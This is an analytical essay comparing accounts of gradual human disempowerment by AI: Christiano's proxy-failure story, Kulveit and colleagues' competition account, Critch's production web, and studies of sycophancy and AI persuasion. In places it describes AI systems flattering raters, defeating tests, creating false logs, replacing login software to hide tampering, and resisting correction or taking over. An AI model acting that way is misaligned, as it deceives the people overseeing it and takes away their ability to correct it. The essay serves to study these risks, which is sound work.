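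The co-author who had objected to the dilemma offered a case in which the powerful also lose. A leader might accept a bargain that makes him rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI takes over his domain and does as it pleases. Davidson answered that this must involve misalignment, since otherwise the leader could hand over to an AI that represented his interests. The co-author disagreed, because the leader had knowingly made the trade. He feared that people would deliberately build power-seeking systems even if they knew how to build safer ones. If he is right, misaligned systems could be in use even after the technical problem of alignment is solved.

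This dispute is partly about the word "aligned", but even with an agreed definition, the accounts would still differ on whether the people at the head of an institution can redirect the AI systems that run it. Suppose the chair of the pension fund learns that the obedient AI's plan will leave even the trustees with no influence in ten years. If she can order a different plan and keep her job, people like her hold the power, as Davidson predicts. If she would lose her job for giving that order, and her successor would face the same choice, then nobody controls the institution that the AI is obeying.

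Davidson's position looks somewhat stronger. Leaders might find it easier to get their way if obedient AI systems replaced the colleagues and officials who can now refuse to cooperate. The history of the British monarchy is consistent with this, since the kings lost their power to parliaments made up of people. For everyone to lose power to obedient systems, something else would have to keep leaders on a course that none of them wants. The strongest candidate in Kulveit's account is competition between the institutions they lead.

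## Whether people keep the ability to see and correct what is happening

The chair of trustees in the pension example can order a different plan only if she finds out where the present one leads. Even then, someone has to carry out her order. Correcting an institution takes four abilities, which a town with contaminated tap water can illustrate:

- *Seeing*: residents notice that people are falling ill.
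- *Understanding*: an engineer traces the illness to a corroded pipe and knows how to fix it.
- *Authority*: the council has the legal power to order the repair.
- *Leverage*: the water company obeys, because the council can stop paying it.

If the town loses any one of these abilities, the water stays bad. The two accounts of slow failure differ on which ability people lose first, and therefore on what would help.

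### Evidence in 2019, leverage in 2025

In *What failure looks like*, the evidence becomes unreliable first, as in the earlier cases of the police and the legislators. National statistics come under the same pressure, because Christiano counts appearing prosperous among the measurable goals the whole system pursues. Soon afterwards, people no longer understand the situation well enough to agree whether the AI systems' purposes are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

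People lose their authority last. Generals can still issue orders on the day the army ignores them, and they discover only then that they have no leverage. On AXRP, Christiano said that by that stage people couldn't take the work back from the AI systems, both because they would have no other way to get it done and because the systems could stop them.

In the 2025 account, people may see and fully understand the problem. The workers in the earlier tax example could read in a newspaper how much parliament planned to cut from their payment, and could work out why. But the government would not need anything from them, so it could keep its elections and oversight boards and still lose very little by ignoring an inconvenient report.

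An honest audit would therefore do more good in Christiano's story than in Kulveit's, where it might tell people what they already know. This holds at least early in Christiano's story, while people could still act on the audit.

People who lose leverage could also lose their understanding later. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes governments that keep moving analysts from long-term work to the latest visible crisis. The experts leave, and eventually nobody remains who could challenge an AI system's recommendations. In the paper's simulation, human capacity to govern falls below the point of recovery after 15 to 20 years. Formal rights to contest decisions, combined with a guaranteed minimum of attention for high-impact problems, delay that point to 25 to 35 years. These figures aren't based on data from any government, so they illustrate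 the argument but add little support to it.

### When nobody understands the important domains

In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a world in which AI systems write most code, run factories and investment firms, handle complicated lawsuits and would fight any war. People working in these areas rely on AI to tell them what is going on. He doesn't think this is bad in itself. Most people today couldn't explain how an Amazon warehouse works, but they trust that somebody could. But in his scenario, very few people understand the most important domains, and eventually perhaps nobody does.

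Developers then have to judge AI systems by their results, which brings back the problem of proxies. AI systems also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, including ordinary law enforcement. Christiano expects this kind of monitoring in his optimistic futures too, where good AI keeps bad AI in check. So people could lose their understanding and still be safe, but their safety would depend on the AI systems' goals.

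Christiano gives examples of how a system that seeks high ratings might corrupt the results people see. It might flatter the person rating it, write code that defeats the particular tests that person runs, or create false logs. It might also replace the program that engineers use to log in to a server, so that they can't work out afterwards what happened. Engineers who catch any of this will give the system a low rating, but Christiano says it is unclear whether that would teach it not to tamper or to tamper only where nobody will flag it.

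Christiano also says that if these problems are real, researchers will probably get clear experimental evidence in advance. He was less hopeful in 2019, when he worried that society might get no medium-sized warnings. However, a laboratory result may persuade fewer people than a public failure would. He agreed with a questioner that people would be more likely to understand AI systems if there were fewer of them and more human work went into deploying each one.

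### Counting who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), two researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, try to make the loss of control measurable in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions, and model a decision in terms of *decisive coalitions*. A coalition is usually defined as decisive between two options if the group always chooses the one that all the coalition's members prefer, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if removing any member would make it no longer decisive. In a committee of five that votes by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

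Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways AI can change these coalitions.

*Human disenfranchisement* means that fewer people take part in a decision. If a committee shrinks from five people to three, any two of them can make the decision.

*AI enfranchisement* means AI systems join the people who decide. Suppose they take two of the five seats. There are still ten minimal coalitions, and each includes at least one person. If AI systems take a third seat, one of the ten coalitions consists entirely of AI systems, which can now outvote the two remaining people. A chart of AI-held seats would rise by one each time, so it wouldn't show that the third seat mattered more than the others.

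*AI agenda control* means that AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide. Imagine three councillors choosing between a library, a park and a clinic:

| Councillor | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Library | Park | Clinic |
| B | Park | Clinic | Library |
| C | Clinic | Library | Park |

In a vote between two options, the library beats the park, the park beats the clinic, and the clinic beats the library, each by two votes to one. An AI system that shortlists two options can get the result it favours by leaving out the option that would beat it. The councillors vote freely, nobody lies to them, and every decisive coalition on the council is still human. Most real disagreements aren't circular like this, but a system that cuts forty options to three still has plenty of influence. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux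 calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people wouldn't know about the options that the AI had excluded. To capture agenda control, the count has to treat the AI system as another decider, whose agreement an option needs before anyone can vote for it.

The model's main formal result is that the erosion has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. An absolute monarch or a jury that has to be unanimous would also satisfy this condition, so a monitor needs to know who is in the coalition to tell whether AI is involved.

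Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from the end state. The AI systems would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI systems from so many processes would be complex and costly. These reasons are plausible, but they don't follow from a count of coalitions. They are claims about institutions and about what happens after a decision has moved to AI systems. A count of who settles decisions in parliament would miss the general whose army ignores him, unless it included those who have to carry out the decisions. In June 2026 Boudreaux said his team was still developing the audits that would apply the model to new AI systems.

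### What happens to one person's judgement

Two studies from 2026 come closer to measuring how well individual people see and understand what is happening. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 paper with Kulveit, worked on one of them, *Who's in Charge?*, with two researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It covers 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. It looks for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, and for ones in which users hand the AI moral judgements or actions that ought to express their own values, such as writing a message to a partner.

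A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one graded the rest for each kind of risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the larger model's grades fell within one level of a human rater's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

The most common severe risk was that the user would form false beliefs. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the sample. Most often the AI had agreed too readily with what the user already believed, though sometimes it had invented facts. In 0.048% of conversations there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% there were signs that the user had taken an action that didn't reflect their values. Some of these users had sent messages that the AI wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

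At least one kind of risk was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. Severe cases were rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 of them daily.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up than average. This is the finding most relevant to Christiano's argument, because a developer who trained on such ratings would be optimising a proxy that can improve as users' judgement gets worse. The study also found that a model Anthropic had trained to score responses for being helpful, honest and harmless sometimes gave the riskier response a higher score.

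The measured rates of actual harm are probably too low, since someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never come back to tell it. The study also covered only single conversations, so it can't show whether a person's judgement gets worse over months. Among rated conversations, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may be because different people were giving ratings.

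In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments (with plans published in advance), covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a randomly assigned person or AI system that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who chatted to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

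| Human persuaders | Points gained over the comparison group | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They voted on which positions to use, had about eight hours of paid preparation before their first attempt, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments reliably did better than the AI.

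The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of that partner's claims that were wrong.

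This is good evidence for Christiano's distinction between winning Bob's vote and helping Bob decide how to vote. An AI system can get much better at persuading Bob without getting any better at informing him, and he may not notice.

However, most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In the fourth experiment, where people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence, compared with an unrelated chat. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and few voters would spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot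 without being paid.

### Why neither study is about institutions

Unlike one person in a chat window, a parliament or a court has opposing sides, written records and procedures for appeal, partly because individuals are easy to mislead. If AI systems mislead ten thousand voters in different directions, the errors may largely cancel out, but they add up if the systems all push the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models could decide which positions the models promote. Neither study measured whether the errors cancel out or add up.

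Neither study measured authority or leverage. Someone who sees what is happening, and can't be persuaded otherwise by a chatbot, may still be unable to change it. *Who's in Charge?* draws this distinction and describes the loss in the 2025 account as more permanent and more structural, because it reduces what people can do. The two studies therefore support the early stages of Christiano's story better than they support Kulveit's.

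### A benefits office that approves 99%

Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 disability claims a month, and an AI system recommends a decision on each one. Staff approve 9,900 of the recommendations and change the other 100. The minister tells the public that a human makes every decision.

The 99% figure is compatible with either few or many wrong decisions. In one office, the AI might get 120 claims wrong and staff catch 100 of them, so 20 people receive the wrong decision. In another, it might get 600 wrong and staff again catch 100, so 500 people receive the wrong decision. (Both cases assume that staff never change a correct recommendation.) RAND suggests tracking how often people override AI over time, but a fall from 5% to 1% could mean either that the AI has improved or that staff have stopped checking its recommendations.

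Managers could find out by planting 200 recommendations they know are wrong in the queue each month and intercepting them before they reach a claimant. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, staff in the better office should catch about 167 and staff in the worse one about 33.

Managers could also ask staff to decide a random sample of claims before seeing the AI's recommendation. If staff agree with the AI on 88% of these but approve 99% of the recommendations they are shown, seeing the recommendation changes at least 11 decisions in every hundred. That isn't necessarily bad, since the AI may be right more often than the staff, but an independent panel would have to check whether it is. Boudreaux similarly writes down his own ideas before he consults a model, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

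People also need enough time to check the AI's work. Ten staff each handle 50 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which gives them nine minutes per claim. If the caseload grows tenfold and the office hires nobody, they have 54 seconds. That is enough time to read the AI's summary of a medical file but not the file itself, so they see only the facts the AI selected. Staff are also likely to understand the work less over time. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, warns in the CBS News article that people lose skills they no longer practise, and that nobody may then be able to fix the system when it goes wrong.

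Whether staff have authority depends on details of the software, which determine who forms a decisive coalition, meaning a group that can settle a claim together. An employee who can award a benefit without any recommendation is a decisive coalition of one. If the software won't process a claim until the AI has recommended something, an award requires both of them. If recommendations take effect automatically after 48 hours, the AI can settle a claim alone and the employee can only object before then. Even a formal power to object may have little effect if approval takes one click and an objection takes a two-page form.

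An inspector would judge leverage by following the 100 changed decisions to check whether the claimants were paid, and then whether the AI stopped making the same mistake. If staff correct the same error about epilepsy 20 times a month for a year, they help 240 people, but the AI keeps making the error and the cases staff miss stay wrong.

Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* argues that even a perfectly explained decision is still imposed if there is no clear path to recourse. A claimant who understands why the AI turned her down still needs to reach someone who can reverse the decision.

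The most revealing test is for staff to stop approving anything, though managers would rather not run it. If no claimant gets paid without the staff, managers have to negotiate within days, and the staff have the leverage that organised resistance depends on. If managers can switch to automatic approval the same afternoon, the staff had very little leverage, even if they were catching five errors in every six.

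## How much competition each account needs

Managers who could run the benefits office without its staff still need a reason to do it. The office has no competitors, so the reason would be lower costs, faster decisions or fewer arguments. An insurance company has a further reason, because a rival that replaces its claims staff with AI can offer cheaper policies and take its customers. If such competition is what pushes people out, an agreement among all the companies or countries involved could achieve a lot that one careful company or country could not achieve alone.

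### Training, markets and states

The two accounts involve three kinds of competition. In training, a developer selects among competing versions of an AI system. Companies compete for customers and investment, and states compete for wealth and military strength.

The failure in Part II of *What failure looks like* requires only competition between versions of an AI during training. A company with no rivals would still choose between versions by their scores, and could select an influence-seeker by accident. Christiano thinks that if AI progress is fast enough, the same basic problems will occur inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. Competition between companies might even help prevent the failure, since an AI system that diverts money to its own projects makes its owner's products more expensive.

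In Part I of Christiano's 2019 account, companies, police forces and legislatures chase measurable success, and most of them would do so even without rivals. Christiano mentions competition between states mainly to explain why slowing down would fail. Some governments may slow down, but he expects them to fall behind rapidly, both economically and militarily. A single world government wouldn't have this worry, though its proxies could still fail.

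How severely a country is punished for caution depends on how much growth it gives up. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and the cautious one grows by 2% a year. If the other grows by 4% a year, it takes about 36 years to become twice as large. If AI lets it grow by 30% a year, it takes less than three. "Rapidly" is therefore a fair description only if AI makes growth much faster than it has been.

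Wei Dai gave rivalry a larger role in his comment under the post. He thought AI-managed companies could gain a lot by merging, because AI systems can become copies of each other and avoid the coordination costs that people have. Some countries might forbid such mergers for safety. Others would allow them in order to get ahead, until a single AI controlled each one's whole economy.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, competition is at work from the first replacement of a worker to the point where nobody can turn back. Kulveit and his co-authors expect decision-makers at all levels to face pressure to reduce human involvement, and expect those who resist to lose their place to those who don't. But several of the reasons they give for replacing people would also apply to a company or state without rivals:

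| Reason to replace people with AI | Does it need a competitor? |
|---|---|
| Companies with strict human oversight decide more slowly and lose business | Yes |
| AI systems are cheap to copy and can work without a break | No |
| Wage, safety and tax rules make people costlier to employ than AI | No |
| Companies and workers stop paying for training in jobs that AI may soon do | No |
| States that rely on people for defence and production fall behind other states | Yes |
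| Automated administration is faster and cheaper | No |
| AI officials don't build their own power bases or defy orders out of conviction | No |

Without competition, many organisations would still replace people with AI, but one that refused could keep its staff indefinitely. It would earn less than it might, but no rival would take its place. An organisation with competitors can refuse only for as long as it can afford to. The 2025 account uses this competitive pressure to explain why the loss of influence would be permanent, since it doesn't assume that AI systems would stop people from reversing course.

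### What history says about states

Kulveit and colleagues draw on *Anarchy as Architect* by MacInnes and colleagues (2024), which argues that competition between states strongly affects how well they treat their people. Under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory", even if it is bad for people. An invention that looks beneficial can leave people worse off if it gives unequal states a competitive advantage. The earlier comparison of bronze and iron weapons fits this argument. If AI armies and factories work equally well under any government, democracies will lose whatever advantage they now get from educated and willing citizens.

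*Technological Change and the International System* offers more systematic evidence on the effect of rivalry. It finds that, over the past two hundred years, states adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few of them. Changes in concentration came before changes in adoption, and governments' policies to promote new technology were related to their worries about growing competition. This is good evidence that rivalry speeds up adoption, but it is not evidence that adoption reduces citizens' influence. Over the same two centuries, many countries gave the vote to far more people.

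*War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions a well-known explanation that rulers extract more from their populations because they need to pay for wars. The paper argues that leaders try to maximise their resources whatever the level of outside competition, because they also face competition at home. It finds that international competition can speed up centralisation, but only where states already have reasons to prefer ruling directly. If rulers treat AI the same way, they will automate tax collection and policing even when no foreign power threatens them. A treaty between states would then remove less of the pressure than the 2025 account suggests.

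### The production web

Critch's "production web" story, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, falls between the two accounts in both date and argument. The story begins with software that helps managers run their companies. The software turns out to be able to do nearly all of a manager's job, sometimes even a chief executive's, and companies that don't use it begin to fall behind.

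The most automated companies find it quicker to deal with each other than with people. Those in materials, construction, utilities and a few other industries form a network that needs nothing from outside, and within a few years most of their workers leave with generous retirement packages. The network switches to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves regulators with few records to audit. Its goods are so cheap that harm to consumers is hard to prove in court.

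Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely keeping it content. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the network for their basic needs and can't stop it. The network gradually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells several versions of the story to show that the details matter little. In one, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Countries with stricter rules have to do the same or lose significance. In a much faster version, automated organisations have deals with almost every major company within 150 days.

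He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will hurry to catch up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than one member to leave. Similarly, Critch thinks that correcting or shutting down one AI system or company may not stop the production web, and may even be harder than changing the conditions under which all of them compete.

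Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert on the forum), who contributed to the idea, says that the explanation is the structure of the market: whether there are monopolies or unions, where regulation applies, and whether companies are likely to capture the regulator. This implies that the outcome isn't inevitable, since markets differ in these respects. Critch also points out that some processes of this kind are beneficial, and gives the example of a proposal to have regulators compete to find good ways of controlling AI.

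Like the 2025 account, the production web involves competition, but its companies don't clearly do what their owners want. Critch describes their true objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices, which is closer to Christiano's proxies. Commenters on the post took this to mean that the story depends on ordinary misalignment. They argued that a company run by an aligned AI could automate, invest and trade as hard as any other and still let its shareholders decide what to do with the proceeds. If food became scarce, such a company would work to secure it. They also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading.

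Critch replied that the board would already have told the automated chief executive to act too quickly for such conversations, because other boards were doing the same. The boards might all prefer to slow down together, but they fail to agree. He also expected companies that aim only to acquire more resources to outcompete those with other aims. This explains quite well how boards would lose control of daily decisions. It doesn't fully explain why shareholders who still own everything would never collect, unless collecting costs a company so much that it can't survive.

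In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gives a 50% chance, on top of other risks, that people will gradually cede control of the Earth to advanced AI and go extinct as a result. He expects industries that can together sustain an economy without people to be gradually automated, which requires more than competition. A company that has automated everything except its supply of machine parts still depends on whoever makes the parts, so people keep some leverage until the last essential industry can run without them.

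### From 90% of the market to under 10%

The arithmetic used earlier for influence-seeking AI systems also applies to companies. Suppose companies with close human supervision have 90% of a market, and rivals that let AI systems decide have the other 10%. If the ratio of the rivals' sales to the supervised companies' sales grows 20% a year, the supervised companies fall below 10% of the market after about 24 years, when the ratio has risen 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. If the ratio doubles every year, this takes about six years.

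If a government put a levy on unsupervised AI that cancelled half of its 20% advantage, the supervised companies would last about 46 years.

| Years | Share of supervised companies, rivals 20% faster | With the levy | Ratio doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 78% | 85% | 22% |
| 10 | 59% | 78% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 19% | 57% | under 0.01% |
| 30 | 4% | 34% | under 0.01% |

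The levy nearly doubles the time available, but the supervised companies still lose. To save them, it would have to cancel their competitors' entire advantage. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such measures sacrifice some of the value AI could create, and that the more they sacrifice, the greater the incentive to get around them.

The supervised companies don't have to shrink in any of these cases. If their sales grow by 3% a year, they double in 24 years, even though their share of the market has fallen to about a tenth. "Displaced" can therefore mean bankrupt or merely outgrown, and an outgrown company may still serve its customers and employ its staff.

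The model leaves out several things that could change the result:

- *Switching.* Supervised companies can give up supervision when they see rivals pulling ahead. If a tenth of them, measured by sales, do so every year, the rest fall below 10% of the market in about 11 years instead of 24.
- *Customers' preferences.* Some people will pay more for a human doctor, teacher or judge of their insurance claim. If such customers account for 30% of spending and never change their minds, the supervised companies can't fall below 30%. This protection lasts only while those customers have money to spend.
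- *Law.* A rule that requires supervision everywhere in a country removes the advantage inside that country. It doesn't remove competition from abroad, which is how the strict countries in Critch's story come under pressure.
- *Limits to substitution.* AI may do some parts of a job badly or not at all. If a task that only people can do holds up everything else, companies that have automated the rest still need people and may have to pay them more.

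The most important assumption is that the rivals' advantage repeats every year. If giving up supervision instead brought them a one-time gain of 20%, the supervised companies' share would fall from 90% to 88% and stay there.

Two participants in an online discussion of the 2025 paper disagreed about much the same point. One defended the paper by imagining two teams, each made up of people and AI. The first team asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The second asks for the same, on condition that its people stay in charge. The participant predicted that only the first team would survive, and that its people would not be in control.

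The other participant asked why both teams couldn't survive. If the AI systems were aligned, the second team's AI could gather resources in the same way and then defer to people about how to use them, which would put the team at almost no disadvantage. Keeping people alive wouldn't be a serious disadvantage either, since this participant estimated that feeding everyone takes about 1% of the world's output. Making the AI systems trustworthy might delay the team, but only once.

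Which of them is right depends on what staying in charge involves. If people have to approve each decision, the delay puts them at a disadvantage that keeps growing as rivals' AI systems get faster. If people only set the aims and check the results, the disadvantage may stay small. But this lighter supervision is also weaker, as it was at the benefits office, where staff had 54 seconds to check each claim. The case for the 2025 account is therefore strongest if people can keep real control only by slowing decisions down year after year.

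### Do those who resist lose their place?

A fair test would follow similar companies for years, some that supervise AI closely and some that don't, and compare how much they grew. High adoption of AI would be little evidence of what happens to companies that limit it, since a company may adopt AI because it is useful and still keep people in charge.

AI companies are a more direct case because they have to decide how much to slow down for safety while their rivals continue. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a policy that dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. The argument about competition would predict this, since a company that promises to pause whatever its rivals do risks losing its place to them. But no rival had displaced Anthropic for keeping the pledge, so the change shows only that a company loosened a commitment.

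OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training during 2026. Leading companies can therefore stop part of their work for a while even in a very competitive industry, which counts against a strict reading of the claim that resistance fails.

A short pause counts for less against the claim that resistance fails *eventually*, because a company that pauses briefly loses little market share even if competition is fierce. Suppose a company has half of a market and stops growing for a month, while its rival keeps growing at a rate that would double its sales in a year. The company's share falls from 50% to about 48.6%. If it stopped for two years, its share would fall to 20%. Pauses that last weeks therefore can't show whether companies could hold back for longer without losing much of the market.

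*Gradual Disempowerment* cites the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2015), who suggests that economic and military competition can constrain outcomes on a large scale even if everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices for a time. That exception makes the claim harder to refute, because its defenders can call any example of restraint temporary. They would need to say how long a company or country must hold out, and how much it must give up, before its survival counts as evidence against the claim.

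### What happens if people fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects to the gradual accounts for a different reason. He doubts that people would let the process continue. He mainly criticises the 2025 paper by Kulveit and his co-authors and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He says that both include only *reinforcing* feedback, where each loss of control makes the next one more likely, and leave out opposing feedback, as when people who lose their jobs organise and force a government to restrict AI.

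Jedlička finds many cases in which technological change provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI, and other opponents of AI have held hunger strikes or tried to corrupt training data. He thinks resistance could become stronger than in the past, because many of the workers threatened by AI are highly skilled and may be better at organising.

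He imagines one political bloc of AI entrepreneurs, their employees and everyone else whose income depends on the growth of AI, and another of people who know AI mainly through lost jobs or autonomy. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's tradition of social security and workers' rights may help it absorb job losses, while the Chinese government can control how quickly companies deploy AI. These differences challenge the claim that disempowerment would be global.

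People might even resist very advanced AI before it exists. Expectations can change what happens, as when a bank fails because customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks fear of very advanced AI could also do this, by leading people to restrict or stop its development. He calls this a "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by expecting a technological one. Predicting that AI will disempower people could then help to prevent it.

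Some of this criticism is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues consider forces that might slow the process, including regulation, taxes on AI and cultural norms that support human influence, and they discuss revolution as a last resort. But they doubt that people would simply notice the problem and coordinate, because the companies and governments that gain from AI could use their wealth and influence against resistance.

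Their best reply is that resistance could succeed in some countries and still fail globally. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that limits on AI will depend on international coordination and will probably be mostly stopgaps.

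This reply works well against a movement in a small or mid-sized country. It is weaker against one that succeeds in the countries that lead in AI, because those countries would have nobody to fall behind until others caught up. It also doesn't explain who would organise, what they could threaten or when governments would give in, and Jedlička is right that the 2025 paper has little to offer on these questions.

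But his historical examples are less encouraging than his argument needs. He admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. Conflict could also speed up automation. A government that fears riots has more reason to want automated police that never refuse an order, and one that fears a foreign rival has more reason to adopt AI quickly, as *Technological Change and the International System* would lead us to expect. Jedlička says that expectations about AI can encourage people to accelerate as well as to hold back. He presents his mechanisms as a way to widen the range of possible futures, and doesn't claim that they predict which will occur.

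He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them. Whether unrest would come soon enough depends partly on how fast the change happens. In the market example, supervised companies keep a majority for about 12 years if their rivals have a 20% advantage, so voters have several elections to respond. If the ratio doubles every year, supervised companies lose their majority in a little over three years, possibly before the next election.

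## Being comfortable while losing influence

In both accounts, voters are getting richer while they still have time to respond, so they may see little reason to. Christiano expected rising incomes to make it harder for people to agree that anything was wrong, and *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that strong growth could hide a shift in economic power.

The two accounts explain the prosperity differently. In Christiano's account, wealth is one of the measurable goals that AI systems are good at reaching, and it may eventually mean less than it seems to, as it did for the investors whose advisers misled them. In the 2025 account, people get money from shares, government payments or a basic income, and it still buys what they want, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions.

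### Relative, absolute and permanent disempowerment

*Relative disempowerment* means that people keep considerable wealth and spending power but have a shrinking share of influence. In the economy, a growing share of activity serves purposes unrelated to people. In the state, crime may fall and public services improve while elections change less and less. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural case to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, although their cultures are marginal within modern states.

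*Absolute disempowerment* means people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms, even in a rich economy. Kulveit and colleagues imagine people who can't afford necessities but still have cheap virtual entertainment and mood-altering drugs.

Neither term specifies whether people could recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls disempowerment *permanent* only if humanity has lost both its meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and every realistic way of regaining it. Even a large and prosperous population could be permanently disempowered. To have meaningful influence, people need working institutions through which they can shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the rules for AI. They don't need to supervise every action or understand every machine.

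How bad a loss is doesn't determine how long it lasts. After a flood, a town under emergency rule might go without elections and clean water for a year, which is an absolute but temporary loss. A rich country could permanently lose its influence without anyone going hungry.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also distinguishes the influence people have now from their chance of avoiding a permanent loss of influence. If AI systems make nearly every decision in a country, its people have little influence today, but their chances may be good if they can still dismiss the systems. If people haven't regained their influence by a certain date, that doesn't prove the loss is permanent.

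### Twice as rich, with a nineteenth of the share

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of ordinary goods a year, and people receive 95% of the income. Output then grows by 20% a year for 20 years, which makes it about 38 times as large. Over the same period, people's share of income falls to 5%, and the rest goes to activities that AI systems direct for other purposes. People's income still roughly doubles, from 95 units to 192.

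If the ratio of AI income to human income grows at a steady rate along the way, that rate has to be about 34% a year. The table continues the same trends for another ten years. Its last column covers land, which doesn't grow with the economy, and is based on the assumption that 10% of all income is spent on renting it.

| Year | Output | People's share of income | People's income | Land they could rent by spending everything |
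|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95% | 95 | All |
| 5 | 249 | 81% | 202 | All |
| 10 | 619 | 50% | 310 | All |
| 15 | 1,541 | 19% | 288 | All |
| 20 | 3,834 | 5% | 192 | 50% |
| 25 | 9,540 | 1.2% | 114 | 12% |
| 30 | 23,738 | 0.3% | 66 | 3% |

People's income more than triples by about year 12 and then declines, but it stays above its starting level until about year 27.

Land becomes a problem sooner. At the start, people can rent 95% of it for a tenth of their income. In year 20, the same share of their income rents only 5%. People who spend a fraction *f* of their income on land get a fraction *f* × *s* / *r* of the land, where *s* is their share of all income and *r* is the share of all income spent on land.

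This formula shows when the relative loss becomes absolute. If people need a fifth of the land for homes and food, then once *s* falls below 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, they can't get that much even if they spend everything. That happens in year 23, when their income is still about 45% higher than at the start.

The loss stays relative if AI systems have little use for land. If only 1% of all income was spent on land in year 20, people could rent all of it for a fifth of what they earn. If better farming and taller buildings cut the land people need to a tenth, the loss wouldn't become absolute until about year 31. The example also assumes that people have sold or lost at least half of the land by year 20, because the rent on all of it would bring them 10% of all income, twice their share that year.

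Kulveit and colleagues have the same worry about energy and raw materials. If AI systems can use these resources more efficiently than people can, there will be economic pressure to divert them from human uses. They also describe how people could become worse off in absolute terms without any shortage. As people's share of total spending falls, companies may stop maintaining infrastructure and supply chains that only people need.

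### Can people stay in charge by owning things?

The example leaves open how AI activities come to receive 95% of the income. Davidson expects this income to reach people through their capital or through taxes on AI. He suggests that the state use AI taxes to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns, so that people don't rely on the government for a new payment every year.

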